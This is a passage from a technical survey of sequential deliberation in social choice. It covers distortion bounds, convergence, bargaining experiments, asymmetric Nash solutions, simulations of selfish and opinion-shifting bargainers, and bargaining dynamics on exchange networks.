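The distortion is low for small minorities because they rarely get their way, and for large ones because it matters little which side wins. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − 4f + 2f² = 0, so the maximum is at f = 1 − √2/2, or about 0.293. The distortion there is (1 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.2071, which Fain and colleagues round up to 1.208. Social cost is the sum of the losing votes over all questions. Since the expected cost of each question is at most 1.208 times its minimum, the same is true of the total. The answers are not independent, because the same pair bargains over every question, but this does not affect the expected total.

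Tu and Goel (2026), in *Anchored Sequential Deliberation*, show that the bound is exact even on a line. The worst case is a group with 70.7% of the agents at 0 and the rest at 1, in which the minority wins about 15% of the time. If the bliss points are spread evenly along the line, the distortion is only π − 2, or about 1.14. Tu and Goel also give the formula that gives the long-run figures for the five agents above. If a share G of the bliss points is at or below a given number, the decision is at or below that number with probability G²/(G² + (1 − G)²).

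In a median graph, majority votes on all the questions would always produce the outcome with the lowest social cost, even in the worst case. But the organiser would have to know what the questions are, and often she doesn't. Sequential deliberation is for those cases and for groups too large to poll.

### How many rounds it takes

The starting point soon stops affecting the outcome. On any question, the original answer no longer matters once the organiser draws two agents who agree with each other. This happens with probability f² + (1 − f)² in each round, which is at least one half, so the chance that the original answer still matters after t rounds is at most 1/2ᵗ.

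Fain and colleagues use this to show that the expected distortion after t rounds is at most about 1.208 + 6/2ᵗ. Getting within ε of 1.208 takes at most

log₂(1/ε) + 2.575

rounds. Nine rounds are enough to bring the bound below 1.22, and they involve at most 20 people. The number is the same for a group of 100 and a group of 100 million, and it does not depend on the number of alternatives or on the first disagreement outcome.

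Tu and Goel compare two bargaining runs on a line. The runs start at different points but use the same random pairs. The expected gap between them at least halves every round, so runs that start at 0 and 10 are less than 0.02 apart on average after nine rounds.

Once the starting point no longer affects the decision, more rounds do not make the outcome of a single run more reliable, because the decision keeps moving. An organiser with time for many rounds could record the result of every round and see where the results cluster. Fain and colleagues mention this option but do not analyse it.

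### What simpler procedures lose

The simplest alternative is random dictatorship, which adopts the bliss point of one randomly chosen agent. For the five agents above, its expected cost is 20, compared with 17.4 for sequential deliberation. On a yes-or-no question, the expected share of losers is 2f(1 − f) under random dictatorship and f(1 − f)/(f² + (1 − f)²) under sequential deliberation. Since f² + (1 − f)² is at least one half, the long-run expected cost of sequential deliberation is never higher than that of random dictatorship, on any median graph and for any positions of the agents.

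The difference is largest when nearly everyone agrees. If 99 people want a no and one wants a yes, random dictatorship has a distortion of 1.98, because there is a 1% chance of imposing the yes on 99 people. For the yes to win under sequential deliberation, the organiser would have to draw the dissenter twice in one round, so the distortion is about 1.01.

Squaring social costs gives more weight to rare but very bad decisions. In the same example, the expected squared cost is 99 times the lowest possible under random dictatorship, but only about twice the lowest possible under sequential deliberation. The ratio for random dictatorship grows without limit as the minority shrinks. Fain and colleagues prove that the ratio for sequential deliberation never exceeds 41, even outside median graphs, and state that it never exceeds 3 within them. At most 41/400 of decisions, or about 10%, can therefore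 have a social cost at least 20 times the minimum. *Random Dictators with a Random Referee* (Fain, 2018) shows that another procedure with three random agents also keeps this ratio bounded. Two of them name their favourites and the third chooses between the two, so nobody has to negotiate.

Fain and colleagues use lower bounds to work out how much of the improvement comes from bargaining and how much from repeating it. Each bound is the distortion that a procedure cannot avoid in some median graph if it can only choose certain outcomes.

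| Outcomes the procedure can choose | Distortion in the worst case |
|---|---|
| An agent's bliss point | At least 2 |
| An agent's bliss point or the median of three | At least 1.316 |
| Any point on a shortest path between two agents' bliss points | At least 1.125 |

The first bound comes from a star, in which the only links join a central alternative to each agent's bliss point. With 100 agents, the centre has a social cost of 100, while each bliss point has a social cost of 198 because the other 99 agents are two steps away. Two agents who bargain from a third agent's bliss point would choose the centre straight away. Asking the agents for longer lists of favourites does not bring the bound below 2 unless the lists cover a fixed share of all the alternatives.

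For the other two bounds, imagine a long list of proposals, each of which every agent supports independently with probability p. If p is below one half, the best plan includes none of them. A single round of bargaining that starts from a third agent's bliss point approves each proposal with probability 3p² − 2p³, and this leads to a distortion of

1 + 3p − 8p² + 4p³.

The maximum is about 1.316, at p ≈ 0.226. At that p, about 13% of the proposals pass after one round, while a long sequence of rounds would reduce that to about 8%.

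The third bound applies to any bargaining method whose outcome lies on a shortest path between the two agents. With p = 0.25, two agents both support one proposal in 16, and any such outcome includes those proposals even though three quarters of the group oppose them. This alone produces a distortion of 1.125, so a better bargaining method could improve on 1.207, but not by much.

A single round can still be useful when people's time is short. Goyal, Sakshuwong and colleagues (2023), in *Low Sample Complexity Participatory Budgeting*, study votes on how to spend public money. If two random voters bargain once, with a third random voter's ballot as the disagreement outcome, the distortion is at most 1.66, and it reaches 1.38 in some cases. Taking a median of three random ballots without bargaining gives a distortion of at most 1.80.

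### Why exaggeration does not pay

Agents who know that their statements affect the decision may exaggerate. If a platform took the midpoint of two reported bliss points, an agent at 9 paired with an agent at 6 could report 12 and move the result from 7.5 to 9, its own favourite. Suppose the platform instead takes the median of the two reports and a disagreement outcome of 4. The result is then 6 whether the agent at 9 reports 9, 10 or 12, and a report below 6 would make the outcome worse for that agent.

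The argument for median graphs again goes question by question. An agent's report matters only if the partner's answer differs from the current one, and then the report decides the result, so honesty is best in that round. Later rounds do not change this, because the resulting answer either survives to the end or is replaced by one that a later pair would have agreed on anyway. Fain and colleagues conclude that honest reporting is a subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium, meaning that at every stage, no agent gains by misreporting if everyone else is honest from then on.

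The theorem applies to reports made to a platform that computes the median. People who negotiate directly could bluff or hold out for more. In the simulations of *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining* (2023), discussed in the next section, selfish bargaining pushed the distortion above 1.208.

The final outcome is also Pareto-efficient, meaning that no alternative is better for someone and worse for nobody. This holds even though each pair considers only its own interests. Suppose there were such an alternative. On every question where the last pair agreed, the outcome has the answer they both wanted. The alternative must have the same answers there, or at least one of the pair would be worse off. The same reasoning applies to the second-last pair, on the questions where they agreed and the last pair did not, and so on back to the first pair. Any remaining questions still have the answers from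 the first disagreement outcome, which was some agent's bliss point. Changing any of these answers would make that agent worse off, so the alternative is identical to the outcome.

### Outside median graphs

In other spaces, pairs may find compromises that suit nobody else. Suppose a town needs a meeting place, and everyone lives ten minutes from the central square. Any two residents also know a café that is slightly less than ten minutes from both their homes and almost 30 minutes from everyone else's. Every pair chooses its own café over the square, so almost everyone walks nearly 30 minutes instead of ten. More rounds do not help, because each new pair moves the meeting to another café. With enough residents, the distortion approaches 3.

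The group's mean distance from the bargaining result is, on average, at most three times the minimum. Let zᵢ and zⱼ be the two bargainers' distances from the best alternative. The result lies on a shortest path between the bargainers, so its distances from them add up to at most zᵢ + zⱼ. By the triangle inequality, the result is then at most zᵢ + zⱼ away from the best alternative. For a random pair, this sum is on average twice the group's mean distance from the best alternative, or twice the minimum. Any agent's distance from the result is at most its distance from the best alternative plus the distance from there to the result, which adds the minimum once more.

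Fain and colleagues call the example contrived, since every pair needs an alternative of its own that it very slightly prefers to the best one. They also show that some spaces that are not median graphs have a much lower bound. In one example, each agent wants to spend a whole budget on a single item, but any division is possible. If the current plan gives 60% to the library, 20% to the gym and 20% to the theatre, a supporter of the library and a supporter of the gym will split the theatre's share and agree on 70% for the library and 30% for the gym. The distortion here is at most 4/3, compared with 2 for random dictatorship. Nobody has yet characterised the spaces in which pairwise bargaining works well.

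### Small groups that compare two options

Later work returns to elections with a fixed list of alternatives. The rule that picks the winner uses only voters' rankings of the alternatives, and we judge it by its distortion under the worst set of distances that fits those rankings. Without deliberation, the lowest distortion a deterministic rule can guarantee is 3. For rules that use chance, the best guarantee lies between 2.113 and 2.125, according to *Improved Metric Distortion Bounds for Deterministic Weighted-Tournament Voting Rules* (2026).

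In *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation*, Goel, Goyal and Munagala (2025) ask whether conversations in small groups can improve on these figures. The figures can't improve if each group of a fixed size names its favourite from the whole list, because the café example also works for groups of three or ten. Goel and colleagues therefore give each group only two alternatives at a time. They choose the overall winner by the Copeland rule, which picks the alternative that beats the most others. One alternative beats another if it wins in at least half of the groups.

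In Goel and colleagues' averaging model, a group backs the alternative with the smaller total distance to its members. Suppose A is at 0, B is at 10 and three voters are at 1, 6 and 6. B would win a vote by two to one, but the total distance is 13 to A and 17 to B, so the group backs A. The voter at 1 cares a lot and the two at 6 are nearly indifferent, and the researchers assume that the first can persuade the others.

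In their random-choice model, stronger preferences make a side more likely to win but don't guarantee it. A voter's bias is the difference between their distances to the two alternatives, divided by the distance between the alternatives. The voter at 1 has a bias of 0.8 towards A and the other two each have a bias of 0.2 towards B, so the group chooses A with probability 0.8/1.2, or two thirds. The probability is the same if each member switches sides with a probability equal to the other side's share of the total bias, and the group then follows a randomly chosen member.

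| Group size | Averaging model, distortion at most | Random-choice model, distortion at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.414 | 3.35 |
| 3 | 2.78 | 2.31 |
| 4 | – | 1.91 |

Groups of three are enough to beat the deterministic limit of 3 in the averaging model, and groups of four are enough to beat the randomised limit of 2.11 in the random-choice model. The bounds for both models approach 1 as the group size k grows, and in the averaging model the excess over 1 shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

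Larger groups help because they average out individual differences. An inferior alternative can win a vote if slightly more than half the voters barely prefer it and the rest strongly oppose it. A large random group includes strong opponents in about the same proportion as the whole population, so most such groups judge correctly.

Pairs do badly partly because of ties. Suppose 71% of voters are at A, 29% are at B, and mixed pairs back B. Half of random pairs then consist of two A supporters, and the other half back B, so B can win even though its social cost is about 2.4 times A's.

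### Matching voters who disagree

*Deliberation via Matching* (Munagala, Ye and Zhang, 2026) gets better results from pairs by choosing them differently. For every two candidates, it pairs up as many voters as possible who disagree about them. Each pair backs the candidate with the smaller total distance from its two members, and the rule adds the pairs' choices to the individual votes. In the example above, A has 71 of 100 votes and B has 29. Even if all 29 matched pairs back B, B reaches only 58, so A wins.

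With two candidates and equal weight for votes and verdicts, the distortion is at most 2, compared with 3 for the best deterministic rule without deliberation. Munagala and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule that uses only the votes and the pairs' verdicts can do better. Suppose that two voters prefer A, one prefers B, and each mixed pair backs B. If the two A supporters are exactly at A and the other voter is at B, with ties going to B, then A is twice as good as B. If the A supporters are instead halfway between the candidates, B is twice as good as A. The votes and verdicts are the same in both cases, so any deterministic rule must choose the worse candidate in one of them.

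With more candidates, equal weights and the Copeland rule give a distortion of 4. Munagala and colleagues reduce it to 3 by counting each verdict as about 0.732 of a vote and using a different test for the winner. For every rival, the winner must receive at least 36.6% of the combined weight, either against that rival or against a third candidate who receives at least 63.4% against that rival. No other choice of these numbers brings the distortion below 3 with this procedure. Without deliberation, general voting rules can also reach 3, but rules that use only comparisons between two candidates cannot do better than 3.11.

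With many candidates, the full procedure would require a lot of work from each voter. But using a random sample of voters for each pair of candidates gives nearly the same guarantee. If the electorate is large enough relative to the number of candidates, hardly anyone has to compare more than one pair or take part in more than one conversation.

| | Sequential deliberation | Small groups, averaging model | Matching |
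|---|---|---|---|
| Who talks | Random pairs, in turn | Random groups of fixed size | Pairs who disagree |
| What they can choose | Any outcome they can think of | One of two listed alternatives | One of two listed candidates |
| If they do not agree | The previous result stands | No disagreement outcome | No disagreement outcome |
| Distortion in any space | At most 3 | At most 4.414 for pairs, 2.78 for threes | At most 3 |
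| Distortion in median graphs | At most 1.208 | No separate bound | No separate bound |

The two later models also assume that the people who talk are more generous. Take voters at 1 and 6 who compare A at 0 with B at 10. Their total distance is 7 to A and 13 to B, so under averaging they back A. If B were the disagreement outcome in a bargain, the voter at 6 would refuse A, because A is 6 away and B is only 4 away. The averaging model therefore describes people who can persuade each other, or who care about each other's losses, rather than people who bargain for themselves. Munagala and colleagues leave open whether their results hold for bargaining with a disagreement outcome or for voters whose opinions change as they talk.

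## When bargainers depart from the Nash solution

The 1.208 bound assumes that every pair reaches the Nash bargaining solution. Without Ben's heater, Ann and Ben could depart from their solution of 20 degrees in three ways. Ben might be the stronger negotiator and get 21. Ann might make a mistake, or give in to pressure, and accept 23, which she likes less than having no heating. Or they might settle on 20 but change their tastes, so that Ann now likes 19 best and Ben 21. Unequal power still produces a deal that both prefer to no deal, but error and pressure may not. A change of taste does not affect today's deal, but it does affect later bargains and the standard by which we judge them.

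### How people bargain

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1985), in *Testing non-cooperative bargaining theory*, studied a game with two rounds of offers. The second person can reject the first offer and make a counteroffer, but much of the money is gone by then, so the first person has reason to ask for more than half. Their results counted against the idea that people split the money equally. Neelin, Sonnenschein and Spiegel, in *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Theory of Bargaining*, got the same result with two rounds. When they allowed more rounds, neither the strategic theory nor equal splitting fitted what people did.

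Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the prediction that a fallback affects a deal only if somebody would prefer the fallback, and it did well compared with the conventional prediction. Under the resulting rule, which economists call "deal me out", the bargainers split equally unless that would leave one of them below their fallback, in which case that person gets exactly what the fallback is worth to them. Ben's heater is no better for him than 20 degrees, so deal-me-out leaves the thermostat there, while the Nash solution moves it to 21.

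Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, let 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo bargain in pairs without a fixed sequence of offers. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, whose eggs earned them real money. Participants could chat and make any offer at any time. About 86% of pairs agreed, and 99% of the agreements allocated all the hens.

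In one round, one person's hens laid two eggs each and the other's laid one, and each person would get 30 hens if they failed to agree. The Nash solution gives each person 75 hens, because it does not depend on the units used to measure each person's gains. Most pairs instead gave 50 hens to the owner of the better layers and 100 to the other person, so that both earned 100 cents or yen.

Over all twelve versions of the task, 45.5% of agreements gave equal earnings and 27.7% matched the Nash solution. (The two coincide in some versions.) Equal division was often far off when it was wrong, though. By average distance from the actual deals, deal-me-out came closest, and the Nash solution did better than equal division. About 15% of agreements left someone with less than they would have had by walking away. People were less willing to do this when equality cost the person with the better fallback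 more:

| Share of the fallback given up for equal earnings | Agreements with equal earnings |
|---|---|
| 17% | 32% |
| 44% | About 19% |
| 62% | None |

These results count against the Nash solution when it is applied to money payoffs. But Nash's theory concerns satisfaction, which the experiment did not measure directly. Someone who accepts 100 cents when refusing would have earned them 180 may value fairness at more than 80 cents, in which case the deal is not a mistake. The participants were also nearly all students bargaining over small sums.

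Fallbacks had less effect on deals than the Nash solution predicts. Under that solution, an extra hen in a person's fallback adds half a hen to their share of the deal. Navarro and Veszteg found that it typically added about a tenth of a hen, although the effect was larger in the most unequal situations. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had participants earn their fallbacks instead of receiving them from the experimenter, which might have made people feel more entitled to use them. The fallbacks still had less effect than predicted.

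This matters for sequential deliberation because the fallback is the only thing one pair passes on to the next. If every pair ignored it and settled on the midpoint between their bliss points, the distortion in the worst-case group for Nash bargaining, with 70.7% of agents at 0 and the rest at 1, would rise from 1.207 to 1.414. That is the same distortion as if one random agent decided alone. Real pairs don't ignore fallbacks completely, so this is a limiting case. Failed talks are less of a problem, since the organiser loses only a round.

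### When one side is stronger

The usual way to model unequal power is the asymmetric Nash solution, which maximises

(agent 1's gain)^α × (agent 2's gain)^(1 − α),

where α, between 0 and 1, is agent 1's bargaining power. At α = 0.5 this is the ordinary Nash solution. According to Anbarci and Sun (2012), in *Asymmetric Nash Bargaining Solutions*, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed it in 1972, and Ehud Kalai gave a much simpler derivation in 1977. Kalai dropped Nash's condition that people in identical situations gain equally. The weighted products are what remains, as *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009) explains, and each of them is equivalent to an ordinary Nash bargain among more people. An agent with α = 0.75 bargains like three people with identical tastes facing one opponent.

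Suppose that agent 1's bliss point is 0, agent 2's is 10 and the disagreement outcome is 14. At an outcome o between 6 and 10, agent 1 gains 14 − o and agent 2 gains o − 6. (Agent 2 prefers 14 to any outcome below 6, and both agents lose as o rises above 10.) The gains add up to 8, and because this sum is fixed, their weighted product is largest when they are in proportion to their weights. Agent 1 therefore gains 8α, unless that would push the outcome above 10.

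| Agent 1's power α | Outcome | Agent 1's gain | Agent 2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.8 | 7.2 | 0.8 |

Power helps only agent 1, whose bliss point is further from the disagreement outcome. Agent 2 already gets its bliss point with equal power, so it has nothing left to gain. If the disagreement outcome lies between the two bliss points, say at 4, power changes nothing, because even a weak agent can refuse a move that hurts it.

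Unequal bargaining power makes no difference to a group whose agents are all at 0 or 1, because the current decision is never outside the range of a pair who disagree. The group that is worst for Nash bargaining therefore gets no worse, but other groups do. An example is a group of four agents at 0, 5, 5 and 10, where a coin toss decides who is stronger in each pair and the stronger agent takes the whole gain. If the current decision is 10 and the agent at 0 meets one at 5, equal power would move the decision to 5. A stronger agent at 0 can move it to 0, since for its partner 0 is no worse than 10. In the long run the decision is at one end or the other 25% of the time instead of 20%, and the distortion rises from 1.2 to 1.25. With 29.3% of the agents at each end and the rest in the middle, the distortion rises from 1.207 to 1.26.

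So unequal power can break the 1.208 bound, but in this example even the most extreme inequality exceeds it only slightly. The general bound of 3 still holds, because the proof by Fain and colleagues requires only that the result lie on a shortest path between the two bargainers.

Where might α come from? One answer is patience. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky showed in 1986 that when two people take turns making offers and the time between offers is very short, the result approaches an asymmetric Nash solution. If waiting costs Ben 3% of the value per day and Ann 1%, Ann's power is 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75. Another answer is the procedure. Anbarci and Sun describe one that produces any chosen α, for two people who get nothing if they fail:

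1. Agent 1 proposes a division that gives it s.
2. Agent 2 makes a counteroffer that gives agent 1 t, and names a probability p that the talks continue. Otherwise both get nothing.
3. If the talks continue, agent 1 chooses between t and a reduced version of its own proposal, worth s × p^((1 − α)/α).

Agent 2 will offer agent 1 just enough to make it accept, so t = s × p^((1 − α)/α), or p = (t/s)^(α/(1 − α)). Agent 2's expected gain is p times its own share. This gain is largest at the asymmetric Nash solution, the split that maximises t^α × (agent 2's share)^(1 − α). If agent 1 asks for more than this solution gives it, agent 2 lowers p, and agent 1 does worse than if it had proposed the solution at the start.

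Small errors can also have the same effect as unequal bargaining power. Anbarci and Sun describe a 1991 model by Hans Carlsson in which two people state their demands at the same time, each with a slight error, and a fixed rule divides whatever they leave unclaimed. As the errors shrink to zero, the outcome approaches an asymmetric Nash solution whose weights depend on that rule.

*Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives the usual reason for adding weights to any bargaining solution: people in otherwise identical situations may differ in power. But a weight chosen afterwards can explain almost any deal. If the two agents above settle on 8, we can say that α was 0.75, and if they settle on 9, that it was 0.625. Differences in power explain such deals only if the same person is strong in other bargains too. Navarro and Veszteg tested this by estimating how many extra hens each participant tended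 to get over all rounds, whatever the situation. The most common value was zero, and an advantage of more than 10 hens out of 150 was extremely rare. They conclude that their data do not support the extensive use of asymmetric solutions. However, their participants were anonymous strangers. A landlord and a tenant, or an employer and a job applicant, may differ far more in patience and experience than two students do.

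### A simulation of selfish pairs

Gokul Dharan, Hunter Guru and Michael Sun simulated two departures from Nash bargaining in *Almost-Nash Sequential Bargaining*. They placed 300 agents on a line from 0 to 1 with 50 possible decisions. The agents' bliss points formed three clusters around random centres, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Every run had ten rounds of sequential deliberation, and they did 1,000 runs for each of three rules:

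| Rule | Mean distortion |
|---|---|
| Nash bargaining | 1.16 |
| Selfish bargaining | 1.24 |
| Nash bargaining, then opinions shift | 1.17 |

They conclude that sequential deliberation is quite sensitive to whether each pair reaches the Nash solution.

Each agent has a selfishness score, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. The selfish rule then works as follows:

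1. Find the pair's Nash bargaining solution.
2. Take the difference between the two selfishness scores and multiply it by a random number between 0.9 and 1.
3. Move the decision by that amount towards the bliss point of the more selfish agent.

The average difference between two such scores is 0.2/√π, or 0.113, so the average move is about 0.11, more than twice the standard deviation of a cluster. If the three clusters coincided, a decision 0.11 from their centre would have a distortion of about 2.8. Groups with little disagreement probably account for much of the long upper tail that Dharan and colleagues found under this rule.

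The rule is meant to represent unequal bargaining power, but unlike the asymmetric Nash solution, it does not require both agents to accept the result. Suppose that the bliss points are 0.2 and 0.8, the current decision is 0.5 and the agent at 0.2 is more selfish. Power should not change the decision here, because any move would hurt one of the agents, who could keep 0.5 by refusing. The selfish rule still moves the decision to 0.39, which is 0.41 from the weaker agent's bliss point instead of 0.3. If the more selfish agent's bliss point is 0.45 instead, the rule hurts both agents, because the decision overshoots 0.45 and again lands at 0.39, which is 0.06 away instead of 0.05. And if the Nash solution is already the more selfish agent's bliss point, which is common on a line, the printed formula divides zero by zero.

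The simulation therefore tests a severe case of error or coercion. Fain and colleagues assume that no agent accepts less than its fallback, so we can learn little about milder departures from pairs who do. The hen experiment suggests that real people sometimes accept less, but mostly to share equally. The selfish rule instead moves decisions in favour of whoever is more selfish.

Dharan and colleagues also found that selfish bargaining hardly improved after the first round, and they suggest that it has a lower bound of about 1.22. A simpler explanation is that each round adds a new push. Later pairs can correct earlier pushes, but the last one remains however many rounds there are. The figure of 1.22 depends on how widely the selfishness scores and the clusters are spread.

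The 1.208 bound applies to the expected distortion in every possible group, with at most another 0.006 after ten rounds. An average of 1.24 over many groups is therefore evidence that the selfish rule exceeds the bound in at least some of them, though the paper gives no margin of error. Averages of 1.16 and 1.17 over one family of random groups do not show how either rule performs in the worst group. The 1.125 bound also concerns the worst case, and many groups have lower distortion, such as the 99 people with one dissenter. It is therefore not a floor for these averages, although Dharan and colleagues treat it as one and note that 1.16 lies between the two bounds.

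### When the talk changes opinions

So far the agents have kept the same bliss points throughout. Fain and colleagues ended their paper by asking whether stronger guarantees are possible if each agent's opinion moves slightly towards the other agent's opinion and the disagreement outcome whenever two agents deliberate. Dharan and colleagues designed their third rule partly with this question in mind. The pair first reaches the Nash solution, and then each agent moves its bliss point:

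1. Find the midpoint between the partner's bliss point and the disagreement outcome.
2. Work out whether that midpoint is to the left or the right.
3. Move in that direction by 1 divided by the agent's own selfishness, times a random number between 0.9 and 1.

Since selfishness is close to 1, the step is about 0.95, nearly the length of the whole line. An agent at 0.4 whose partner is at 0.5, with a disagreement outcome of 0.6, would jump to about 1.35. The program probably did something else, because the published plots show opinions gathering near the middle and, according to the paper, the printed algorithms are simplified. Perhaps agents moved by a share of the distance to the midpoint, but with the printed weights that share would be about 95%, which is not a slight shift. So it is unclear which rule the figure of 1.17 describes.

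Whatever the step was, the simulation could barely show its effect on bargaining. Dharan and colleagues point out that ten rounds involve at most 20 of the 300 agents. A shifted opinion can influence the decision only if the agent who holds it bargains again. In about 54% of runs no agent bargains twice, so the shifts cannot change the decision.

This also limits the answer to the open question. Sequential deliberation needs only about nine rounds, even among millions of people, so almost nobody in a large group bargains twice. A lasting change of opinion after each talk therefore can't affect the decision much. It could matter in a small group, or if the talks went on long enough for most people to take part several times.

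### First or final bliss points

Even with many rounds, the answer depends on whether we measure social cost from the agents' initial bliss points or their final ones. If pairs who meet move all the way to the midpoint of their opinions, the group ends up at the mean of its initial opinions, as in the sensor networks. Everyone then has the same bliss point, so any pair will choose it.

In the group with 70.7% of agents at 0 and 29.3% at 1, that common opinion is 0.293. This decision gives everyone exactly what they want according to their final bliss points, but measured against their initial ones its distortion is 1.414, compared with 1.207 if nobody had changed their mind. With 99 agents at 0 and one at 1, the decision would be 0.01. It would move 99 agents slightly away from their first choice for the sake of one, and the distortion would be 1.98. On a line, the median minimises the total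 distance from the agents' initial bliss points, but averaging leads to the mean.

Measuring distortion from the agents' final bliss points does not guarantee a lower ratio either. Suppose that three agents are at 0, 4 and 8 and the decision is 5. The social cost is 5 + 1 + 3 = 9, compared with a minimum of 8, so the distortion is 1.125. If the agents all move halfway towards 4, to 2, 4 and 6, the cost of the same decision falls to 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. Two agents are now closer to the decision and the third is no further away, but the minimum cost falls to 4, so the distortion rises to 1.25. Something similar may have happened in the simulation by Dharan and colleagues, who suspect that the shifting optimum raised their mean distortion from 1.16 to 1.17. Their explanation suggests that they measured distortion from the shifted bliss points.

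The right standard depends on why opinions moved. If a neighbour explains that the proposed library would flood every spring, a person's new view is better informed, and it would be odd to judge the decision by the old one. If people gave way because they were tired or intimidated, their first opinions are a better guide to what they want. Seeing where Ann sets the thermostat when she is alone would help to tell the two cases apart, though some pressure has lasting effects.

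In *A Projected Gradient Dynamical System Modeling the Dynamics of Bargaining*, Pinheiro, Pinto and colleagues (2011) build a model in which the pressure to agree itself changes beliefs. A seller and a buyer disagree about an asset's price because they assign different probabilities to future events. Both revise these probabilities step by step until their prices meet, while staying as close as possible to their first beliefs. A weight λ, which Pinheiro and colleagues describe as a measure of bargaining power, determines whose reluctance to move counts for more.

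In a simplified version, the seller starts at 100 and the buyer at 80, and the common price minimises λ times the seller's squared move plus 1 − λ times the buyer's. The result is 100λ + 80(1 − λ), or 95 when λ = 0.75. This price is a weighted average of the two initial opinions, so the seller's bargaining power, λ, acts as an influence weight. The only new information either side has received about the asset is the other's offers. The buyer would consider the price fair after the talks, but would have considered it too high before them.

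### Positions that give way to the current decision

In Tu and Goel's model, opinions change only during a conversation, which avoids the choice between first and final bliss points. Their example is a research lab whose professor drafts a rule for its members. Pairs of students then revise the draft in turn. Large edits take effort and can look confrontational, so students ask for smaller changes than they want. Before each bargain, both agents move a fraction λ of the way from their bliss points towards the current decision. This is the Friedkin-Johnsen rule with susceptibility λ and the current decision as the only neighbour. The agents then reach the Nash solution between these temporary positions. Tu and Goel measure social cost from the original bliss points.

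Suppose the current decision is 4 and the bliss points are 6 and 9. With λ = 0.5, the agents argue for 5 and 6.5, and the Nash solution is 5. Without this anchoring, it would be 6. On a line, the decision always moves 1 − λ times as far as it would without anchoring.

Smaller steps mean that the starting point matters for longer. The expected gap between two runs with different starting points but the same random pairs shrinks at least to (1 + λ)/2 of its size each round, instead of to half. In return, the decision swings less. Tu and Goel prove that stronger anchoring never raises the long-run expected cost, whatever the distribution of bliss points. For bliss points spread evenly from 0 to 1, their formulas give:

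| Anchoring λ | Rounds that are enough to come within 0.01 of the long-run distribution | Long-run distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1.142 |
| 0.5 | 17 | Between 1.040 and 1.056 |
| 0.9 | 90 | Between 1.007 and 1.009 |

The proof relies on the social cost being convex on a line, which means that the cost of a point between two others is never more than the corresponding weighted average of their costs. An anchored decision lands between the old decision and the one that the pair would otherwise have chosen, so its cost is never more than the expected cost of choosing randomly between those two with suitable probabilities. Tu and Goel show that the same holds for the total cost of all later rounds.

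As λ approaches 1, the decision stays close to the point where the next bargain's possible upward and downward moves cancel on average. For the five agents at 0, 4, 6, 9 and 10, this point is about 6.08, very near the best outcome of 6, and the distortion falls from 1.16 towards 1.005.

The point is not always near the best outcome, however, and so the worst case does not improve. Return to the group with a share p = 0.707 of its agents at 0 and q = 0.293 at 1. With anchoring, the earlier equation for the long-run probability of a yes becomes an equation for the long-run average decision m:

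m = λm + (1 − λ)(q² + 2pqm), which gives m = q²/(p² + q²) ≈ 0.146.

In this group the social cost rises linearly from 0 to 1, so the expected cost depends only on the average decision. The distortion is therefore 1.207 for every anchoring strength λ. Without anchoring, the minority gets everything it wants about 15% of the time and nothing otherwise. With strong anchoring, the decision stays near 0.146, a small permanent concession to the minority. An organiser who wants a predictable outcome might prefer strong anchoring.

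In Tu and Goel's model, opinion change improves the result for many groups but does not improve the guarantee for all of them. This only partly answers the question that Fain and colleagues left open, because the agents move towards the current decision but not towards each other, and they return to their original bliss points after every talk. The full question, in which agents also move towards their partners and the shifts last, still seems to be unanswered.

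Tu and Goel also assume that everyone has the same λ, and their results apply only to a line. Extending them to other median graphs is difficult because several points can lie the same fraction of the way from a bliss point to the current decision. On a grid, for example, (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0) are all halfway between (0, 0) and (2, 2), so someone who wants to compromise halfway has to choose which parts of the current decision to accept.

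## Repeated offers on trading networks and bargaining between influencers

In a market, a trader's fallback is usually a deal with somebody else, rather than the previous pair's decision as in sequential deliberation. A woman selling her house can turn down one buyer if she expects to find another, but what the other buyer will pay depends on which other houses are for sale. Everyone's fallback depends on everyone else's bargains, so we can't work out the Nash bargaining solution one pair at a time.

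### Offers that depend on other offers

Bayati, Borgs and colleagues (2014), in *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks*, study networks in which each link is a possible deal. The deal between agents i and j is worth wᵢⱼ to the two of them together, and each agent can make at most one deal. Let eᵢⱼ be agent i's estimate of the most it could earn without agent j. The surplus of a deal is what remains after both agents have received their estimates:

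Sᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ − eᵢⱼ − eⱼᵢ.

If the surplus is positive, agent i offers agent j the amount eⱼᵢ + Sᵢⱼ/2, which is the Nash solution with the estimates as fallbacks. Otherwise it offers whatever is left after keeping eᵢⱼ for itself, or nothing if nothing is left. All agents then revise their estimates at once:

new eᵢⱼ = (1 − κ) × old eᵢⱼ + κ × the best offer to i from anyone except j.

The number κ, which is at most 1, sets how quickly agents adjust.

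In one example, three agents form a line. A deal between agents 1 and 2 is worth 2, and a deal between agents 2 and 3 is worth 1. All estimates start at zero and κ is 1. Agents 1 and 3 can trade only with agent 2, so their estimates stay at zero.

| Round | Agent 2's estimate without agent 1 | Agent 2's estimate without agent 3 | 1 offers 2 | 2 offers 1 | 3 offers 2 | 2 offers 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
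| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

In round 1, agent 2 expects 1 from agent 1, so agent 3 has to offer agent 2 the full value of their deal. That offer strengthens agent 2's position against agent 1, so agent 1 raises its offer to 1.5. Agents 1 and 2 trade, earning 0.5 and 1.5, and agent 3 earns 0.

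This is a balanced outcome, the usual extension of the Nash bargaining solution to networks. It meets two conditions:

- Stability: no two agents could both earn more by leaving their current partners and trading with each other.
- Balance: two agents who trade gain equally over their best alternatives, if everyone else's earnings stay the same.

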